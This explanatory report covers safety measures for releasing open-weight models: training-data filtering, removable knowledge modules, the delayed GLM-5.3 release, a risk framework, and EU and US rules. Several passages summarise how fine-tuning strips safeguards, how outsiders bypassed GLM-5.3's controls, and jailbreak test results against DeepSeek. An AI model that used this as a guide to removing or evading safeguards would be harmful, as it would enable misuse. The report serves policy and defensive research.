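At the G7 summit that month, foreign leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to guarantee their countries access to advanced models, according to Transformer. This would make another sudden withdrawal less likely, but the US government would still decide which countries to trust. A government that wants to avoid that could build a public model, as Switzerland did with Apertus, but Apertus is far too weak to replace Fable 5. It could instead keep copies of the best Chinese models, which would be more useful but would leave it dependent on Chinese companies for the next version.

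## Safeguards and rules for releasing capable models

A hospital needs published weights if it wants a model that nobody can switch off, but publishing them also means nobody can switch off a criminal's copy. Some people therefore look for conditions under which developers could publish capable models anyway. Developers might change what a model learns or follow rules for testing and releasing it. Governments could also make these conditions compulsory.

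### Filtering the training data

Most safeguards make a model less likely to use information it has already learned, for example by training it to refuse questions about weapons. EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* argues that this can plausibly work only when people have to use a service the developer monitors, because other users can undo it. The alternative is to remove dangerous text from the data before training, so the model never learns its contents.

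*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, tested this idea, which came from EleutherAI's Stella Biderman. The team, mostly from EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a two-stage filter. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology, and a program then searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in without further checks.

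The rest went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to separate worrying biology from ordinary text. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the language model.

O'Brien and colleagues compared a strong and a weak version of the filter. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak version used the classifier in the final stage and removed only about 5% of documents there. Both versions must have discarded a lot of harmless science, since papers about vaccines and papers about weapons share many words. The team preferred this to letting dangerous documents through.

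They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of text, using the design of one of the Pythia models. They trained one of the models on unfiltered data so that they could attribute differences between it and the others to the filter.

To measure the result, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which they gave the model each choice separately and compared the probabilities it assigned to them.

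### What filtering can and cannot prevent

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general subjects did not fall noticeably.

More importantly, the team tested whether someone could restore the removed knowledge. They fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of biology text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still substantially resisted relearning it. Safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous text. It failed quickly even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles, while the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. Ordinary businesses often fine-tune models on their own documents, so they could remove a safeguard by accident.

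O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find it harder to get good training material than to fine-tune for more than 10,000 steps. Someone who can fine-tune a model at all can usually do it for longer. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and they suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Seger and colleagues observed in 2023 that removing a safeguard is much easier than teaching a model a new dangerous ability. Filtering means the attacker has to teach the ability, which should stop many amateurs but probably not a government with its own biologists.

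A serious weakness of filtering, however, is that a model can still use dangerous information it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. A filtered model that can search the web could therefore use dangerous information it had never learned. Circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied information.

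O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model. But a novice who finds a technical paper may not understand it, and a capable model could explain it. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak to show how much such explanations would help. Tse and colleagues warn that removing knowledge may not be enough in models that learn well from their prompts, as most of the leading models of 2026 do.

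Filtering also works better on facts than on behaviour. A model needs precise knowledge to answer a question about virology, and only a small part of the training text contains it. Rudeness and a willingness to help with fraud don't depend on particular documents. In two other studies, researchers filtered out toxic or harmful text and found that their models sometimes resisted attacks less well than unfiltered ones. Fortunately, filtering seems to work best in biology, where Amodei and others think defence is hardest and the case for withholding weights is strongest.

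EleutherAI released the models, the filtering code and the filtered training data, but "in an abundance of caution" it withheld the documents that the filter had removed. A fully open developer that adopts filtering will probably have to withhold such documents too.

### Modules that a developer can remove

A filtered model has one fixed set of knowledge, so a company that wanted to serve a vaccine laboratory as well as the public would have to train two models, which is extremely expensive at the frontier. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM. Amodei mentioned this research, by AE Studio and Anthropic, in July.

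A language model passes text through many similar layers. GRAM adds a small extra module to each layer for every sensitive subject, alongside a large core that is always active. If $h_{\text{in}}$ is what enters this part of a layer, the output is

$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

Here $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is on and 0 if it is off. During training, text about virology always changes the virology module but only sometimes changes the core, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. To remove that knowledge, the developer sets the module's $m_i$ to 0 or deletes the module.

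The researchers scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict a given kind of text equally well. A score of 1 means the model does as well as one trained normally on everything. In a small experiment with children's stories, a model scored 0.99 on stories about alien encounters, whose module it kept, and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module the researchers had switched off. Models trained separately on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65. The score doesn't fall to zero when a subject is missing, because general knowledge of English helps a model predict any story.

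Roland and colleagues then trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. One GRAM model did about as well as five filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute. GRAM also worked better when only half the training data was labelled by subject, scoring 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to lack, compared with 0.85 for filtering. In further tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger models kept less of the knowledge meant to be removed.

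The evidence that nobody could restore the removed knowledge is weaker for GRAM than for *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about half a million tokens from each removed subject, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They also don't know how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would affect the separation. GRAM has not been used in any Anthropic product, and the company is "not sure it ever will be".

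The researchers suggest that a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights. This might appeal to a company because it could sell the complete model to vetted customers and give the reduced one away. A non-profit that publishes only one version of each model has less use for this approach, though GRAM would still have the advantage of needing fewer labels.

### Problems nobody has solved

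Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, in five groups:

- choosing training data that keeps a model from learning harmful abilities;
- training models to resist later changes or to lose knowledge they already have;
- testing what a model can do after someone has altered it;
- releasing a model in stages;
- tracing where copies and altered versions end up.

Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so researchers can only try to make this difficult and expensive.

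Even filtering, the most promising method, has given mixed results. *Deep Ignorance* reported success, but OpenAI found its own filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal. It is hard to find out which details matter because developers' model cards often omit how much text they removed or how much computing power they used. Companies that publish weights but keep their methods secret are therefore slowing research on how to publish weights safely.

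A developer may also discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter has failed and the model must be retrained, a mistake that could use up much of a non-profit's annual budget. Filters have to work in many languages. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders often need the same knowledge, and nobody yet knows whether filtering can separate what helps one from what helps the other. A model might also work out something dangerous from documents that are individually harmless.

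Labeling hazardous data is another cost. *Announcing Safety Research Grants*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, notes that good labels often require scarce expertise and that it is hard to predict how any one document will affect a model. The company is looking for filters that catch dangerous material without discarding large amounts of ordinary science. EleutherAI now runs an Open-Weight Pretraining Safety Accelerator with FAR.AI, another AI safety non-profit. Small groups could save a lot of money by sharing labels and filters instead of each making their own.

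### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios reported that the company wanted to test and strengthen its safety and security controls because the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

Zhipu published its own scores on two hacking benchmarks, which measure what the model could do but not whether its safeguards worked. Its announcement did not name its partners, so outsiders could not judge their independence. Tse and colleagues later wrote that Zhipu had published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their only source is Zhipu's statement of 14 August, made before most of the testing could have taken place. Zhipu's staff also helped to write the document by Tse and colleagues.

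The delay seems to have covered only part of the GLM-5.3 family. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while those of the main model were still to come. Anthropic later used Flash to build a cheap working attack.

The two weeks before the weights came out gave defenders some time. Zhipu said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. It also offered to scan open source projects for their maintainers. A programmer who learned of a flaw on the first day could probably have fixed it before the release, but many users would not have installed the fix by then.

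The delay did much less to improve the safeguards, which outsiders soon removed or bypassed. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people would modify or use the weights.

Zhipu had also announced the length of the delay before it had the results. A fixed date helps defenders plan, and Hugh Zhang had asked OpenAI for one when it withheld GPT-2. But a developer that has promised a date will find it awkward to change its mind if a test goes badly. OpenAI made a separate decision about each larger version of GPT-2, which gave its evidence more chance to affect the outcome. OpenAI and Anthropic now require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models. The two companies can keep that requirement as long as they like, whereas Zhipu gave up control of GLM-5.3 when it published the weights.

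### The framework of November 2026

The document that cites this release is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Zhipu wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. It applies only to open-weight models close to the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a similar case for not treating open models as a single class, noting that some of the ten most downloaded are about 400 times larger than others. Tse and colleagues ask a developer to take six steps:

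1. Identify the risks. The developer considers how publishing the weights changes the dangers of misuse and accidents. For example, a flaw in one popular model can spread to many products built on it.
2. Set thresholds. "Red lines" are unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" are early warnings. The developer considers where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it could do after modification, and how well society could cope.
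3. Analyse the model. Before release, the developer tests versions that it has deliberately made more dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and compares them with what people can already use.
4. Evaluate the result. The developer places the model in a green, yellow or red zone.
5. Reduce the risk. Filtering the training data is the leading method, because the developer can't monitor users or block requests after release.
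6. Govern the process. The developer sets up review boards and emergency plans, and the companies that adapt or host the model need procedures of their own.

A developer can release a green model in full only if the risk from maliciously altered copies is also acceptable. A yellow model needs a restricted or gradual release, perhaps to vetted researchers first. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Publishing a model's weights removes most of the safeguards outside the model, so an open model reaches each threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one. A model could become safe to publish later if society's defences improve.

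This is more useful than a general promise to be responsible because it requires developers to test what other people could turn the model into, and it includes a warning that several small increases in risk can add up. But it gives no numbers for deciding when the danger exceeds what society can absorb. The decision depends on a "holistic judgment" by the developer, which usually wants to release the model.

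Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but don't assign it to a zone. Under their rules, Zhipu could publish the full weights only if a copy without safeguards posed an acceptable risk. The risk may have been acceptable, but they offer no evidence that it was.

The framework also leaves out the risk of losing control of AI, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. Bostrom's argument that close races leave developers less time for safety work is a reason to question this omission.

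Better tests would help but could not remove the need for judgement. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's parliament that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang (2026), a master's student at Tsinghua University, cites this testimony in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* and proposes that developers state in advance what kind of attacker a test represents, including the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. Developers could then no longer present a test against an unskilled amateur as proof that a model is safe for everyone to use. Writing this down takes little effort, so even a very small group could do it.

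### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, including open ones, but exempts many open developers from some of its requirements. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model under its licence, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers don't have to prepare the technical documentation that others must keep for regulators and supply to customers.

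The Act doesn't require an exempt developer to publish its training data. Its definition of open source is therefore looser than White and colleagues' top class, but stricter than "open-weight" because it also depends on the licence. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption, since the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require some commercial users to make a separate agreement.

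Exempt developers still have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This should be easy for EleutherAI, which already describes its data in detail. A group that fears lawsuits like the one over the Pile may be less happy to comply, because the summary could help rights holders decide whom to sue.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Tse and colleagues list the main duties for these models, whether open or not, as evaluations, adversarial testing, reporting of serious incidents and cybersecurity. Someone who modifies a model can also acquire a developer's duties if the changes significantly affect its capabilities or risk. In principle this includes people who remove safeguards and republish the model, though many of them will be hard to identify.

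A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations in training at

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of weights the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and about 5.5 trillion tokens in its main run, this gives roughly $10^{24}$, a tenth of the limit. EleutherAI's models are much further below it. The Act's heaviest duties therefore don't currently fall on these non-profits.

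But the limit may also miss dangerous models. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights but uses only 40 billion for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By the same rule, its main training would have needed about 42 trillion tokens to reach $10^{25}$ operations. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, but GLM-5.3, the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, could conceivably be below the limit. The Commission can designate such a model by other criteria, although it might do so only after the weights are public.

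### American proposals

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for now, because it thought the evidence did not justify doing so. It did not rule out restrictions later, and recommended that the government monitor the models by collecting and assessing evidence, and be ready to act. Zhang points out that official bodies have recognised limits on publishing frontier weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that nobody has established a clear procedure for deciding when to impose them.

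Governments have since mostly required developers to disclose what they do. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to publish how they manage risk but doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. After Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. If the administration adopted the compulsory tests that Amodei called for in July, groups such as EleutherAI would probably benefit from the exemption for weaker models, which Anthropic has welcomed.

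Leading American companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including the distillation of their models. Antitrust law normally limits such cooperation because competitors could use it to fix prices or exclude rivals. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting this protection only to companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent experts have assessed the risks.

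The think tank, which favours market competition, wants to reduce the world's reliance on Chinese models. These accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Chinese developers also attach fewer conditions to their models. Among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81% of Chinese releases and 29% of American ones used one of two very permissive licences. American companies publish models irregularly, so a start-up can't plan around the next one.

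The Manhattan Institute also cites tests by CAISI in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for the American models tested. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so a developer can publish weights without neglecting safety. Resistance to hijacking protects a business whose AI assistant reads a malicious email, but it does little against someone who has the weights and wants to misuse them.

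The proposal's main difficulty is finding models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones but still safe to publish and hard for rivals to exploit. The Manhattan Institute believes such models exist but admits the range is narrow. As Chinese models improve, American companies would have to publish stronger ones to keep up. The independent assessors would face pressure to approve each release because a comparable Chinese model was already available. A release schedule adds to this pressure unless the law clearly lets a company miss a date when its model fails the assessment.

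### Costs, and developers who ignore the conditions

| Condition | Whom it binds | Cost to a small non-profit | If one developer abroad ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Developers who choose it | Little computing, but expert labels and possibly a repeated training run | That developer's model still has the knowledge |
| Removable modules | Developers who choose them | About one normal training run, plus difficult engineering | The same |
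| Delay with outside testing | The developer that announces it | Little money, but it must find qualified testers | People can use the other model immediately |
| The November 2026 framework | Developers that adopt it | Low for weak models, high near the frontier | Other developers' releases go ahead |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU | A copyright policy and a data summary, with more above the limit | The EU can fine the developer but can't recover the weights |
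| Antitrust exchange | American companies that accept the protection | None, and it could study the released models | American models may win customers, but the foreign one remains available |

An attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards, so a single careless release can undo much of what other developers do to prevent misuse. Once GLM-5.3 was public, for instance, an American company could not prevent much misuse by withholding an equally capable model. But it could still help prevent misuse of the next, stronger model. Its precautions would also protect honest users from accidents, whatever anyone else had published.

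Anthropic accepts that compulsory testing has the same limit unless it is global. The November framework is a modest reason for hope because one of China's leading developers endorsed rules that could have delayed its own releases. Tse and colleagues also report that China's national cybersecurity standards committee wants model developers and open source communities to agree on common safety rules and prohibited uses, though neither document forces anyone to withhold a model.

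Governments could also regulate the companies that distribute and run open models. Tse and colleagues see distribution platforms as one of the few remaining places to check who is using a model. This could work fairly well for Kimi K3, because most people would have to rent the processors it needs, and a cloud company can verify its customers or refuse them. It would work badly for a model that fits on a home computer, because people could copy the file privately and run it without any company's permission.
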